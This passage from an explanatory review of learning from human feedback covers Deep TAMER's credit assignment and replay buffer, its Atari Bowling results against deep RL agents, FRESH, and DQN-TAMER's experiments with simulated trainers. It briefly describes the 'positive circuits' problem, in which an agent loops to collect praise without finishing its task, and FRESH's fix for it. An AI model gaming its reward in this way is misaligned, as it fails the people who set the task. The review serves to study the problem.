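Deep TAMER keeps all these labels as separate examples. If a step has the labels +1, +1 and −1 with equal credit weights, total loss is smallest when the prediction is their average, 1/3. The trainer did not intend that value, but it may still be useful because the agent only needs to know which action has the highest prediction in a given state.

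In TAMER as Li and colleagues describe it, the agent multiplies each signal by the step's credit weight and adds up the results to get a single label. Pressing "good" three times in quick succession therefore produces a label about three times as large as pressing it once. In Deep TAMER, three presses produce three labels of +1, which still average +1. Extra presses make that judgement appear more often in training but do not raise the value the model is trained to predict.

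This should prevent the forgetting seen on the TurtleBot, where a single "good" after many rapid presses lowered TAMER's prediction. Deep TAMER gives that single "good" the same label as each earlier one. Feedback whose sign changes as the agent improves remains a problem, as it is for TAMER.

Overlapping presses also make silence less informative. Like TAMER, Deep TAMER ignores silence, but its wide range leaves few steps without a label. If presses came at random at the average rate, only about 5% of steps would have no press within the following 0.2 to 4 seconds, and the rest would receive a label even if the trainer had no opinion about them.

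### The algorithm

At each step, Deep TAMER does the following:

1. It encodes the two latest screens, computes the four predictions and takes the action with the highest one.
2. It records the state, the action, and the times at which the step began and ended.
3. If the trainer has pressed a key, it pairs this signal with every recorded step whose credit weight is above zero, adds the pairs to the feedback replay buffer, and updates the head using these pairs.
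4. At every tenth step, if the buffer is not empty, it draws several past signals at random, collects all the pairs that belong to them, and updates the head again.

Each update uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a small set of examples, called a minibatch. The algorithm averages the gradients over all the pairs in the minibatch. For a new press, the minibatch contains about 76 pairs with the same label. For a buffer update with four signals, for example, it contains about 304 pairs but only four judgements by the trainer.

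Deep TAMER updates after each press, so the trainer can see an effect without waiting for that feedback to be drawn at random from the buffer. It also keeps learning from earlier feedback in the buffer at a fixed rate, even when the trainer is silent. A Deep TAMER agent may therefore change its behaviour during a pause, unlike a TAMER agent, which does not learn between presses.

Every 100 steps, the agent makes 10 updates from the buffer and typically about 4 from new presses. Over the 18,000 steps of a session, it makes about 1,800 updates from the buffer and 720 from new presses. The total is roughly 2,500, about three and a half times as many as it would make with only one update per press.

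The buffer stores only pairs of a step and a signal with a credit weight above zero, because the others would not change the network. At the end of a session, only about 55,000 of the roughly 13 million possible pairs (18,000 steps × 720 signals) have any weight. If the algorithm drew from all possible pairs, more than 99% of its draws would be useless.

### How the buffer differs from DQN's memory

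The feedback replay buffer resembles DQN's experience replay, but the two methods face different problems. DQN receives an environment reward at every step, though it is often zero. Mnih and colleagues used experience replay to reuse each step, break up runs of similar frames and keep learning stable. Learning can become unstable because the agent's current behaviour determines what it sees next. If the agent comes to prefer moving left, its new data come mostly from the left side of the screen. Training only on these data could trap it in a poor policy or make its value estimates grow without limit.

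Deep TAMER needs this protection less than DQN does. DQN's training target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so the network's errors can feed back into its targets. Deep TAMER's target is the number the trainer gave, which stays the same as the network learns. Deep TAMER's minibatches also contain long runs of consecutive frames, which DQN's random sampling is meant to avoid. Warnell and colleagues introduced the buffer because people press a key too rarely for one update per press to train even the small head.

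Mnih and colleagues' memory kept only the most recent million frames, whereas Warnell and colleagues' kept every signal for the whole session. Each buffer update is as likely to draw a signal from the first minute as one from the last, but early signals are used far more over the session because they are available for more updates and at first share the buffer with few others. If presses arrive at a steady rate, by the end of the session Deep TAMER will have drawn a signal from the end of the first minute about 39 times as often as one from the end of the fourteenth.

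This makes it harder for the agent to follow a trainer whose standards rise. TAMER lets recent feedback count for more, but Deep TAMER keeps training on old praise for throws that the trainer might no longer accept. The updates after new presses only partly compensate, since there are about 48 of them in the last minute, compared with 120 from the buffer. This may matter less in bowling, where the number of fallen pins gives the trainer a fairly fixed standard. In a task where people judge progress, as in the virtual dog experiment, old feedback could do more harm.

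### What a frozen encoder can miss

The head receives only the encoder's 100 numbers. If two screens produce the same 100 numbers, the head makes the same predictions for both, and feedback cannot teach the agent to act differently on them. What the trainer can teach therefore depends on which details the autoencoder preserves. Because the autoencoder was trained to redraw the screen, it may lose details that matter for playing the game.

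The autoencoder is especially likely to lose small objects because they contribute little to the squared error. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball covers 20 of the 25,600 pixels on a screen, each differing from the background by 0.5. Leaving out the ball adds 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the squared error. An error of 0.02 in every pixel, which a person would hardly notice, adds 25,600 × 0.0004, or about 10. Correcting this slight error in brightness would therefore reduce the squared error about twice as much as showing the ball.

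Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much such encoders preserve in 22 Atari games, including Bowling. They trained encoders on frames from random play, froze them, and tested whether linear classifiers could predict facts about the game from the encoders' output. The facts came from the game's memory, and the 16 for Bowling included the positions of the player and the ball and whether each pin was standing. They scored the classifiers with F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

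| Encoder | F1 score in Bowling |
|---|---|
| None (always guesses the most common value) | 0.33 |
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.48 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.50 |
| Network trained to predict the next frame | 0.81 |
| Network trained on the correct answers | 0.95 |

The variational autoencoder, a variant that adds random noise to the encoded numbers during training, was barely better than an untrained network with random weights. For the positions of small objects across all the games, it scored 0.18, while the untrained network scored 0.19 and a network trained on the correct answers scored 0.66. Anand and colleagues think this is probably because an encoder trained to reproduce every pixel is penalized little for missing the few that make up a small object. Their own method, which learns without labels and does not reconstruct the image, scored 0.96 in Bowling on the same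 kind of data, so the frames were not the problem.

These scores do not apply directly to Deep TAMER, because Warnell and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder and gave it two frames instead of one. A linear classifier can also miss information that the head's hidden layers could extract. Deep TAMER agents learned to play Bowling, so their encoder must have kept enough information for that, but it may not have needed to keep much. An agent could do fairly well by always throwing from one good position and spinning the ball at once, which takes little knowledge of where the ball is later. The Bowling results therefore do not show that the encoder would preserve a small object whose exact position mattered throughout a game.

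Random play also limits the scenes in the encoder's training data. If a random agent in Bowling chooses among the four actions with equal probability and each takes effect at once, it has about a 6% chance of waiting ten steps, or half a second, before it throws. Most of its throws therefore come from near the starting position. Once the ball is rolling, the first "up" or "down" makes it spin, and the chance of ten steps without either is about 0.1%. Screens with the character at the edge of the lane, or with a ball that has rolled straight for some distance, would be rare in training, although a good player produces them often. This may not matter much in Bowling, since the lane always looks the same and only a few objects move.

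In other tasks, it can stop an agent from learning. Boney, Ilin and Kannala (2021), in *Learning of feature points without additional supervision improves RL from images*, trained an encoder on 10,000 images from random behaviour and then froze it. The encoder reduced each image to points that tracked parts of the scene, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent took these as input. This worked well for balancing a pole on a cart but less well for making simulated bodies run, walk or stand.

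Boney and colleagues traced the failure in one of these tasks, in which a simulated cheetah has to run. While the agent acted randomly, the cheetah mostly stayed upright, and the encoder learned to place points on all the relevant parts of its body. As the agent began to learn, it sometimes flipped the cheetah onto its back. The encoder had not learned from such images, so it put the points in the wrong places, and the agent kept flipping the cheetah however long it trained. An agent whose encoder continued to learn also flipped the cheetah at first, but soon recovered and learned to run.

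Yarats and colleagues also found that agents did better the more often their encoder was updated with new images. Deep TAMER's encoder could, in principle, have learned from the screens from the session, since an autoencoder needs no labels. But the meaning of the 100 numbers would then have changed while the head was learning from them, and the head would have had to adapt using the same few presses.

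## The Atari Bowling experiment and the comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on one game, Atari Bowling, to see whether people could teach an agent from screen images in minutes and how it would compare with agents that learn from the game's own score.

### The game

The player uses the actions "up" and "down" to move a bowler and choose where to release the ball, then bowls. While the ball rolls, the player can use one of the same two actions, once per ball, to make it spin up or down the screen.

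A game has ten turns of up to two balls each, scored as in ordinary ten-pin bowling. A strike (all ten pins with the first ball) earns 10 points plus the pins from the next two balls. A spare (all ten with two balls) earns 10 points plus the pins from the next ball. The Atari version gives no extra balls after the tenth turn, so the maximum is 270 instead of the usual 300. Ten strikes earn 30 points for each of the first eight turns, 20 for the ninth and 10 for the tenth.

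*Agent57* (2020), which describes a later Atari agent, lists a score of about 23 for random play. A player who knocks down seven pins in every turn scores 70. Knocking down nine pins with the first ball and the last pin with the second in every turn scores 181.

### Nine trainers, 15 minutes each

Nine participants first played two complete games each, learning the rules while Warnell and colleagues recorded how well they played. The participants then had 10 minutes to practise giving feedback and ask the experimenters questions. The experimenters then reset the agent, and each participant trained it from scratch for 15 minutes. Another nine sessions followed the same procedure with linear TAMER, using the same screens.

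The average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' own average score after about 7 minutes. By then it had taken some 8,400 steps and, at the usual rate of one press every 25 steps, received about 340 feedback signals. By the end of the 15-minute session, it had also passed the score of the professional games tester used as the human benchmark for Atari. Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that played better than they did, and the other three trained one that played about as well. The agents' scores rose and fell throughout the session, which Warnell and colleagues attribute to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The linear TAMER agents learned nothing useful in the same time.

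Warnell and colleagues published the scores only as graphs. *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same game, puts Deep TAMER's average at around 180 and its highest score at around 200. The tester's average is between about 154 and 161, depending on the paper. A typical Deep TAMER agent therefore played about as well as someone who makes a spare in every turn, which is still far from a perfect game.

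Warnell and colleagues describe the result as a promising sign for "super-human" performance, but the human scores the agent beat were modest. The trainers' scores came from two games at the start of the experiment, when they may never have played before, and the human benchmark came from a single tester. The result does show that people can teach an agent to play better than they can. This is plausible in Bowling because a trainer can judge a throw just by counting pins but needs exact timing to make a good one. Once an agent has learned a good position and spin, it can repeat them more reliably than a person can.

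### Waiting for the pins to fall

Warnell and colleagues also tested their assumption about the delay in trainers' feedback. Agents trained by eight people using the gamma distribution did worse on average than agents trained by nine people using the uniform one, probably because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell.

The two groups were small and contained different people, so differences between trainers could explain some of the gap. But if the explanation is correct, the right distribution depends on the task, and anyone setting up Deep TAMER for a new game has to guess how long trainers will wait before giving feedback.

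The trainers' habit also shows that they were mostly judging the result of the throw, so a press worked much like a rough score for one ball, given a few seconds after it was thrown. The game's own score comes later, which matters a great deal for the comparison with other methods.

### The comparison with agents that learn from the score

Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C. Double DQN is a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate the value of actions. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel, which all update one shared policy. Both methods trained on the game's score for the same 15 minutes of real time, with 16 copies running for A3C, and neither learned a useful policy.

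Their failure to do so is unsurprising, since *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), which introduced A3C, reports training times of one to four days for A3C and eight days for Double DQN. A comparison with fully trained agents is more informative. Warnell and colleagues cite scores of 35 to 70 for such agents after 50 to 100 million steps. A Deep TAMER session has about 18,000 steps, so these agents had between 2,800 and 5,600 times as much experience and still scored less than half as much as Deep TAMER.

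The lower end of that range, 35, is A3C's score in tests where the agent takes over partway through a game that a person has started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that random play scores 35.2 in such tests and a person scores 146.5. So after days of training, A3C was no better at Bowling than an agent pressing buttons at random. The best Double DQN agent scored 69.6, which is 31% of the way from the random score to the person's.

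Warnell and colleagues write that Deep TAMER needs "just a few thousand time steps", which understates the experience it used. The agents needed about 8,400 steps just to match their trainers, and a full session had more than twice as many. The correction is small next to 50 million steps.

They also compared Deep TAMER with an agent that had help from a person. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DQfD, which first learns from recordings of a person playing and then continues to learn from the score. It held the previous record for this kind of agent on Bowling, with an average of 97. One person had supplied five games with scores between 89 and 149, totaling 9,991 steps, or about 11 minutes of play if each step covers the usual four frames. The two methods therefore took a similar amount of human time, and feedback gave a much better result, even though DQfD then played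 for up to 200 million steps by itself.

Warnell and colleagues conclude that feedback has an advantage when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. The scores fit this, since the demonstrator was not an expert and DQfD scored near the low end of the demonstrations. Demonstrations from a better player might have changed the result. The two experiments also involved different networks and people, and they had different purposes, as DQfD used the same settings for 42 games.

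Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with preference learning, the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, only by argument. They did not test preference learning on Bowling or compare how much human time each method takes. Preference learning needs powerful hardware to run its 10 million or so simulated steps, but its agent can take those steps on its own between human judgements, whereas a Deep TAMER agent can learn only as fast as a person can watch it.

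### What the step count leaves out

The 18,000 steps do not include the random play used to train the encoder. Warnell and colleagues do not say how many screens they used for this training. At 20 steps a second, 10,000 screens would add about 8 minutes, and a million would add 14 hours. But even with a million extra steps, Deep TAMER would have used about 50 to 100 times less experience than the agents that scored 35 to 70. Pretraining therefore casts far more doubt on the claim that the agent learns in 15 minutes than on the claim that it needs little experience.

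A larger problem is that the two kinds of agent did not receive the same information. Each trainer already knew that the aim was to knock down pins, that the bowler's position mattered and that the scenery did not. An agent that learns from the score has to discover all of this by trial and error. The comparison therefore shows how much a person's knowledge helps in this game, but not that Deep TAMER learns more from the same data than Double DQN does. Warnell and colleagues could have tested that by giving Double DQN the pretrained encoder, or a reward for each ball as soon as the pins fell, but they tried neither.

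The comparison was also unequal in how the settings were chosen. Mnih and colleagues had tuned A3C on six games, none of them Bowling, and used the same settings for all 57. Warnell and colleagues chose theirs by intuition rather than by search, because sessions with people are hard to arrange. But they only had to choose settings for Bowling, and they could pick a delay range that suited how people watch this game.

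Finally, the experiment tested only Bowling, a game at which deep reinforcement learning is unusually bad. In Boxing, another Atari game, DQN scores 79 against a human benchmark of 12, according to *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), so a trainer could hardly have had the same advantage there. How far the Bowling result extends to other games depends on why ordinary agents find Bowling so hard.

### Images or a late reward?

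One possible reason is that the agents cannot interpret the screen. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, tested this by training DQN agents on the console's memory and comparing them with an agent that saw the screen. The memory is only 128 bytes, which hold everything the console needs to run the game. In Bowling, the screen agent scored 54 at its best, and the two memory agents scored 58 and 66. All of them played at what Sygnowski and Michalewski call "a rudimentary level". An agent trained on memory still has to learn what each byte means, so the memory is not an ideal description of the game. But if the size of the image were the main obstacle, an input 400 times smaller than Deep TAMER's should have helped more.

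The other possible reason is the timing of the reward. The game adds points only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames according to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). The points for a strike arrive even later, according to Xiao and colleagues, at the end of the next turn and together with that turn's own points. An agent that bowls its first strike by luck therefore sees no reward for it at the time. When the points arrive, they follow a different throw, which may have been a bad one.

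DQN-type agents also tend to learn slowly from late rewards. A reward directly changes the value of only the last step before it. Later updates change the values of earlier steps one at a time, back through the whole turn to the throw.

The way these agents usually treat the score also handicaps them. To use the same settings for every game, the original DQN cut every positive reward down to 1. In Bowling, the agent then receives the same reward for knocking down one pin in a turn as for knocking down nine, so it gets no extra reward for aiming well. This cannot fully explain the low scores, though, because the comparison agent in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* received rewards that still grew with the number of points, and it scored only 71.

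Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly. They started with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and gave it rewards in proportion to the points scored. They then added RUDDER, which moves the reward to the actions that earned it:

1. A network with a memory watches the game and predicts, at every step, how many points the agent will end up with.
2. The change in this prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step.
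3. PPO learns from these new rewards.

For example, if the prediction rises from 5 to 9 when the agent spins the ball towards the pins, the agent immediately gets a reward of 4 for that spin, instead of waiting until the end of the turn.

Plain PPO scored 56 after 200 million frames, and PPO with RUDDER scored 192 with the same images and settings. The scores are averages over only three runs, but the difference is very large. In many of the other 51 games, RUDDER made little difference or lowered the score. Late reward is therefore the best-supported explanation for the poor Bowling scores.

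The demonstration study supports the same conclusion. It included agents that only imitated the recordings, by learning to predict which button the person pressed on each screen. In 38 of the 42 games, the comparison agent that learned from the score did better than the imitator. The four exceptions were Bowling, where the imitator scored 93, and Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which are notorious for rarely giving a reward. Although the imitator also learned from raw images, with under 10,000 labelled steps, it reached a middling score because it had a label for every step.

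A Deep TAMER trainer does by hand what RUDDER does with a network. After watching the ball hit the pins, the trainer can press "good" within seconds, without waiting for the game to add up the points. Learning from images was still an obstacle, since linear TAMER failed with similar feedback on the same screens. That failure is evidence that a deep network helps people teach from images. The comparison with Double DQN and A3C mostly shows the value of prompt feedback in a game whose score comes late.

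### FRESH: feedback on recordings, added to the score

FRESH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses both human feedback and the game's score. The person does not watch live but reviews recordings, so there is no delay to correct for:

1. The agent plays at random and stores 100 recordings. Starting with the highest-scoring one, the person marks actions as good or bad, and can also mark the situation on the screen as good or bad. Playback can be slower than the game, and the person can answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. This continues until there are 500 marks.
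2. A neural network learns from the marks to predict the best action on each screen and whether the situation is good. It makes each prediction ten times, with ten small output networks trained on different random samples of the marks. If the ten disagree too much, FRESH ignores the prediction.
3. A Double DQN agent plays the game and learns from a combined reward.
4. After every 30 games, the person marks more recordings. Whenever 300 new marks have come in, the network trains again.

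The combined reward for a step is

r = rₑ + 0.2 rₐ + 0.1 rₛ,

where rₑ is the reward from the game. The term rₐ is 1 if the agent took the action that the network considers best, and rₛ is 1 if the network considers the next situation good. Otherwise, they are 0.

Xiao and colleagues clipped the game's reward as in the original DQN, so each reward from the game adds at most 1. Five actions approved by the human trainer also add 1. Most of the information about which throws are good must therefore come from the trainer.

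Rewarding every approved step brings back the positive circuits problem that Knox and Stone described, in which an agent collects praise forever and never finishes the task. Xiao and colleagues ran into a version of it early in training, when there were few marks and the agent could get stuck collecting the extra reward in one place. They added a penalty that cancels this reward whenever the screen hardly changes from one step to the next.

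In five runs, each with new feedback, FRESH reached an average score of 187 in Bowling, 21.4% above the human benchmark. It did only slightly worse with feedback on actions alone, but never scored well with feedback on situations alone. When it used one output network instead of ten for each prediction, it scored below the human benchmark and its results varied more. These further tests reused the feedback from the main experiment, so they compare versions of the network and provide little evidence about differences between people.

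The average is close to Deep TAMER's score of about 180, so adding the game score and a full reinforcement learning agent brought little improvement in Bowling. Unlike Deep TAMER, FRESH can't be trained in minutes, because its Double DQN agent still needs many games of practice. FRESH matched the human benchmark on Skiing, another game with a late reward, but Xiao and colleagues collected 5,000 marks before that training started, ten times as many as for Bowling. Bowling may be unusually easy to teach, because each turn involves only a few decisions and every ball has a clear result.

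### Bowling since 2017

Warnell and colleagues remarked that Bowling is difficult for state-of-the-art methods, which was true in 2017 and for some years afterwards. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to DQN in one agent, which did very well on most Atari games. In Bowling it scored 30, while DQN and the versions of it with a single improvement scored between 50 and 77.

The best agents now play the game almost perfectly without any human feedback. *Agent57* reports an average of 251 for the agent of that name and 260 for MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. In the same table, R2D2, a simpler relative of Agent57 with a memory, averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 100, which suggests that some runs learned to play well and others never did.

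Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that Agent57 scored only 34 in Bowling after a billion frames, and 240 after 90 billion. At the console's normal speed, 90 billion frames would take more than 47 years to play. Their own agent, MEME, a more efficient successor to Agent57, scored 262 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares several agents after 200 million frames each. The tests used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising one sequence of button presses.

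| Player | Bowling score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 23 |
| DQN (2015 version) | 30 |
| BTR with RISE (2025) | 31 |
| Rainbow | 43 |
| BTR (2024) | 47 |
| Human benchmark | 161 |
| DreamerV3 | 250 |
| MEME | 265 |

None of the agents scored between 47 and 250. BTR, a recent agent designed to run on a desktop computer, is far stronger than DQN on most Atari games but hardly better at Bowling. BTR with RISE adds a memory, which did not help.

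The successful agents have features that should help with late rewards, though none of these studies isolates the cause of their success in Bowling. DreamerV3, like MuZero, learns a model of the game. Agent57 and MEME add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learn with several discount factors at once. MEME's highest discount factor is 0.9997, which preserves 94% of the value of a reward 200 steps away, compared with 13% at 0.99, a common choice for Atari agents.

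These results overturn part of the 2017 comparison. Agents can now play Bowling well without a human trainer, and the best agents score far above Deep TAMER's average. But Deep TAMER still learns from less experience. A 15-minute Deep TAMER session is 54,000 frames at normal speed, so MEME used about 3,700 times as much play, not counting the pretraining of Deep TAMER's encoder.

The gap in elapsed time is much smaller. Kapturowski and colleagues ran many copies of the game at once on specialised chips and collected about 12,970 frames a second, a rate at which 200 million frames take a little over 4 hours. For a fast-running game, human feedback therefore saves a few hours of computing but takes 15 minutes of somebody's attention. The saving would matter much more for a physical robot, which cannot run faster than real time or practise in 128 places at once.

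Bowling remains difficult to learn with less experience. *Beyond The Rainbow* lists a score of 40 for a fast version of Rainbow that trained on 10 million frames. Atari 100k, the standard test of learning from little experience, allows 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, but its usual 26 games do not include Bowling. Kapturowski and colleagues criticise the test for encouraging researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore, and doubt that some games can be learned from scratch with so little data. *CREW* (2024), a platform for studying how people and AI systems work together, has a different version of bowling with five-minute training sessions, on which plain reinforcement learning did about as well as human feedback.

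## DQN-TAMER: combining human reward with task reward (2018)

A Deep TAMER agent learns only from its trainer. If the trainer leaves early, the agent can keep training on stored feedback, but it gets no new feedback to correct its mistakes. A DQN agent learns from environment reward, which doesn't depend on a trainer, but it may act almost at random for a long time before it finds any. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) combines the two methods so that the trainer helps at the start and the agent relies on environment reward later.

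Arakawa and colleagues wanted a method that would cope with the feedback people realistically give. This feedback is binary, because people find it hard to give fine-grained scores. It arrives after a varying delay, and it is irregular, because people do not react to every action. It usually stops before the agent has finished learning. They also wanted robots to learn from natural reactions such as facial expressions, which a computer will sometimes misread. Earlier studies had dealt with some of these difficulties but, according to Arakawa and colleagues, none had dealt with all five.

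### Two networks, combined only when the agent acts

DQN-TAMER trains two separate networks. One, Q̂(s, a), learns from the environment reward in the same way as DQN. The other, Ĥ(s, a), is a human reward model that learns from the trainer as in Deep TAMER, but without an image encoder. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

Both weights start at 1. The weight on the environment reward, α_q, stays there, while α_h shrinks. With α_h = 0 the agent would be a plain DQN, and with α_q = 0 it would be Deep TAMER. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

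1. It takes the action with the highest weighted sum, or occasionally a random one. The probability of a random action falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over the first 200 steps.
2. It multiplies α_h by 0.9999.
3. If a feedback signal has arrived, it adds the signal to the feedback replay buffer and updates Ĥ, as in Deep TAMER.
4. At regular intervals, it updates Q̂ from the environment reward and Ĥ from the buffer.

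The idea of combining human reward with task reward is older than deep networks. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a TAMER model and then used it to help an agent learn from the environment reward. They call this MDP reward, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. The combined agents did better than agents that used either reward alone.

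In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared the four most successful ways to combine human reward with task reward on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. One of these, action biasing, is essentially the rule that DQN-TAMER uses. It adds the predicted feedback to an action's value when the agent chooses, but doesn't change how the agent learns that value. Action biasing and another method that affected only the choice of action did best. Adding the predicted feedback to the reward did worst, and on cart pole it made no significant difference even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that it is better to steer the agent's exploration directly and let it learn accurate values from its experience.

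### How control passes to the environment reward

Multiplying α_h by 0.9999 at every step halves it about every 6,900 steps. The size of the environment reward also affects how soon it outweighs the human reward.

Suppose an agent in a maze has to go north around a wall to reach a goal in the east. The square to the east is a dead end, but it is closer to the goal, so the trainer praises the move east and punishes the move north. In the maze that Arakawa and colleagues used, reaching the goal earns 1 and every other step costs 0.01. If the route north takes seven steps, its value is 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94, ignoring discounting. Going east first wastes two moves, so its value is 0.92. If both networks have learned their targets perfectly, the weighted sums are:

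| Steps so far | α_h | East | North | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.920 | −0.060 | East |
| 6,900 | 0.5 | 1.420 | 0.440 | East |
| 20,000 | 0.135 | 1.055 | 0.805 | East |
| 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.927 | 0.933 | North |

The choice changes after about 46,000 steps, when α_h falls below 0.01. Until then, the agent follows the trainer's bad advice except when it takes a random action, even though Q̂ already ranks the actions correctly. If the penalty for each step were 1 instead of 0.01, two wasted moves would lower Q̂ by 2, as much as the difference between "good" and "bad". The agent would then follow the environment reward as soon as α_h began to fall. Anyone who applies DQN-TAMER to a new task therefore has to choose weights that suit the size of the task's rewards.

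The decay also depends on the number of steps, not on how much the agent has learned or whether the trainer is still there. After 30 episodes, α_h is 0.05 if each episode lasts 1,000 steps, but 0.94 if each lasts 20. A trainer who comes back after 50,000 steps has almost no influence. Knox and Stone's 2012 method avoids this by increasing the human reward model's weight in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback, and slowly reducing it elsewhere.

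In the long run, only the environment reward affects how a DQN-TAMER agent behaves. This protects the agent from a mistaken trainer, but the trainer cannot permanently teach it anything that the task does not reward. In the museum study with Super Mario, Li and colleagues saw trainers first teach Mario to run to the right, which scored points, and later teach him more complex behaviour such as picking up mushrooms, which scored none. A DQN-TAMER agent would gradually unlearn the behaviour that scored no points.

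### Why delayed feedback misleads DQN

Reward shaping is a simpler way to use both sources. It adds each feedback signal to the environment reward and trains a single DQN on the sum. Arakawa and colleagues included such an agent in their comparison. The agent treats every signal as a judgement of its latest action, which is often wrong when feedback is late.

Their trainer was a program. With the delay switched on, 30% of its signals arrived at the step they referred to, 60% one step later and 10% two steps later. The shaped DQN therefore credited 70% of the signals to the wrong action. Suppose the agent keeps moving one square towards the goal and then one square back, and the trainer judges every move. At the steps when the agent moves towards the goal, the average feedback that arrives is

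0.3 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.2.

When the agent moves away from the goal, the average is +0.2, so the delay has reversed the trainer's judgement. This is an extreme case; if the agent moves steadily towards the goal, neighbouring actions deserve the same feedback and the delay does little harm.

DQN-TAMER applies each signal to the last three steps, which always include the intended step but also two others. In the same back-and-forth pattern, the average label for a good move would still be slightly negative, at about −0.07, when it should be positive. The method limits the effect of these errors mainly by keeping them in Ĥ, which loses its influence over time. In the shaped DQN, the errors become part of the reward from which Q̂ learns. DQN then passes them back to earlier states, and its replay memory can keep supplying them after the trainer has left.

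### The maze and taxi experiments

The simulated trainer gave +1 for a move that reduced the Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of squares counted horizontally and vertically, and −1 for any other move. Arakawa and colleagues varied how often the trainer gave feedback and whether that feedback was delayed.

The maze was 8 by 8 squares, and the agent started five squares from the goal. The agent's input was its own coordinates in one version and the contents of the eight neighbouring squares in the other. In the second version, places that looked alike could require different moves.

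In the taxi task, the agent drove around a 5 by 5 grid, picked up a passenger and took them to a destination. The reward was −1 for each step, +20 for a correct delivery, and −10 for picking up or dropping off the passenger in the wrong place. The trainer judged the distance to the passenger before the pickup and to the destination afterwards. The agent's input was its coordinates and whether the passenger was on board, which allows only 25 × 2 = 50 states.

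None of these inputs were pixels. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 units and needed no pretraining. The experiments therefore test how to combine two kinds of reward, but not whether a person can teach an agent from images.

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with plain DQN, the shaped DQN and Deep TAMER. They ran each test 30 times, three times from each of ten starting conditions, and left out extreme results when averaging.

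| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Maze, feedback without delay | The shaped DQN did better than plain DQN |
| Maze, delayed feedback | The shaped DQN fell to about the level of plain DQN |
| Maze, less frequent feedback | Methods that used feedback learned more slowly; Deep TAMER did especially badly and DQN-TAMER held up best |
| Both versions of the maze, feedback stops after 30 episodes | DQN-TAMER did best; Deep TAMER stopped improving |
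| Taxi, feedback stops after 30 episodes | DQN-TAMER did best |

These results support keeping human reward and task reward separate, although the paper reports them as learning curves, without a table of scores. Arakawa and colleagues also warn that ignoring the delay in human feedback can make the feedback harmful, but their own shaped DQN lost its advantage without ending up clearly worse than plain DQN.

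The DQN-TAMER paper presents the method as robust to a wrong assumption about the delay, because the agent treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely when the true probabilities were 30%, 60% and 10%. This error was mild, since the agent always gave some credit to the right step. The gamma distribution in the Bowling experiment was a much more serious mistake, because it gave the throw almost no credit.

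In a shorter version of the paper, Arakawa and colleagues report one of the harder tests. The agent observed only its neighbouring squares, the trainer gave delayed feedback on 20% of steps, and the feedback stopped after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER stayed ahead of both DQN and Deep TAMER. The graph covers at least 175 episodes, but if episodes averaged 20 steps, α_h would still be about 0.7 after the 175th. The human reward model would then still strongly influence the agent's choices, so the curve may not show how well the agent does once the environment reward mainly determines them.

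### What a simulated trainer leaves out

A program can train hundreds of agents in exactly the same way, so researchers can change the delay or frequency of feedback while keeping everything else fixed, and average out chance differences between runs. Warnell and colleagues could not do this with the people who trained their Bowling agents.

But the distance rule gives the same feedback for a step however well the agent has been doing, whereas the trainers of the virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on the dog's past behaviour. The simulation also leaves out fatigue. The simulated trainer gave feedback at a constant average rate and then stopped completely. In the museum study, trainers gave more feedback at first and then much less, so an agent trained by people like them would receive a different mix of early and late judgements.

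The rule also prevents the positive circuits problem. In a grid, a loop that returns to its starting square has as many moves towards the goal as away from it, so the praise and punishment cancel out. Real people praise more than they punish, so the shaped DQN might do worse with them than it did here, even without a delay.

In other ways, the simulated trainer is worse than a person. It ignores walls, so it punishes necessary detours that a person who could see the maze would approve of. Read literally, its rule for the taxi also punishes a correct pickup or delivery, because neither action brings the taxi closer to anything. DQN-TAMER can learn from the environment reward that these actions are useful, but Deep TAMER cannot. Some of DQN-TAMER's advantage may therefore come from the trainer's simple rule rather than from the difficulties of real human feedback.

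Poole and Lee made a related criticism in their survey, describing the improvement over DQN and Deep TAMER as slight. They considered the overall benefit unclear because Arakawa and colleagues had tested only a few simple environments. They also doubted that feedback based on Manhattan distance represents human feedback, which tends to be positive, depends on the agent's current policy and changes over time. They noted that DQN-TAMER, unlike Deep TAMER, needs an environment reward, so the two methods don't solve the same problem.

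### When some of the feedback is wrong

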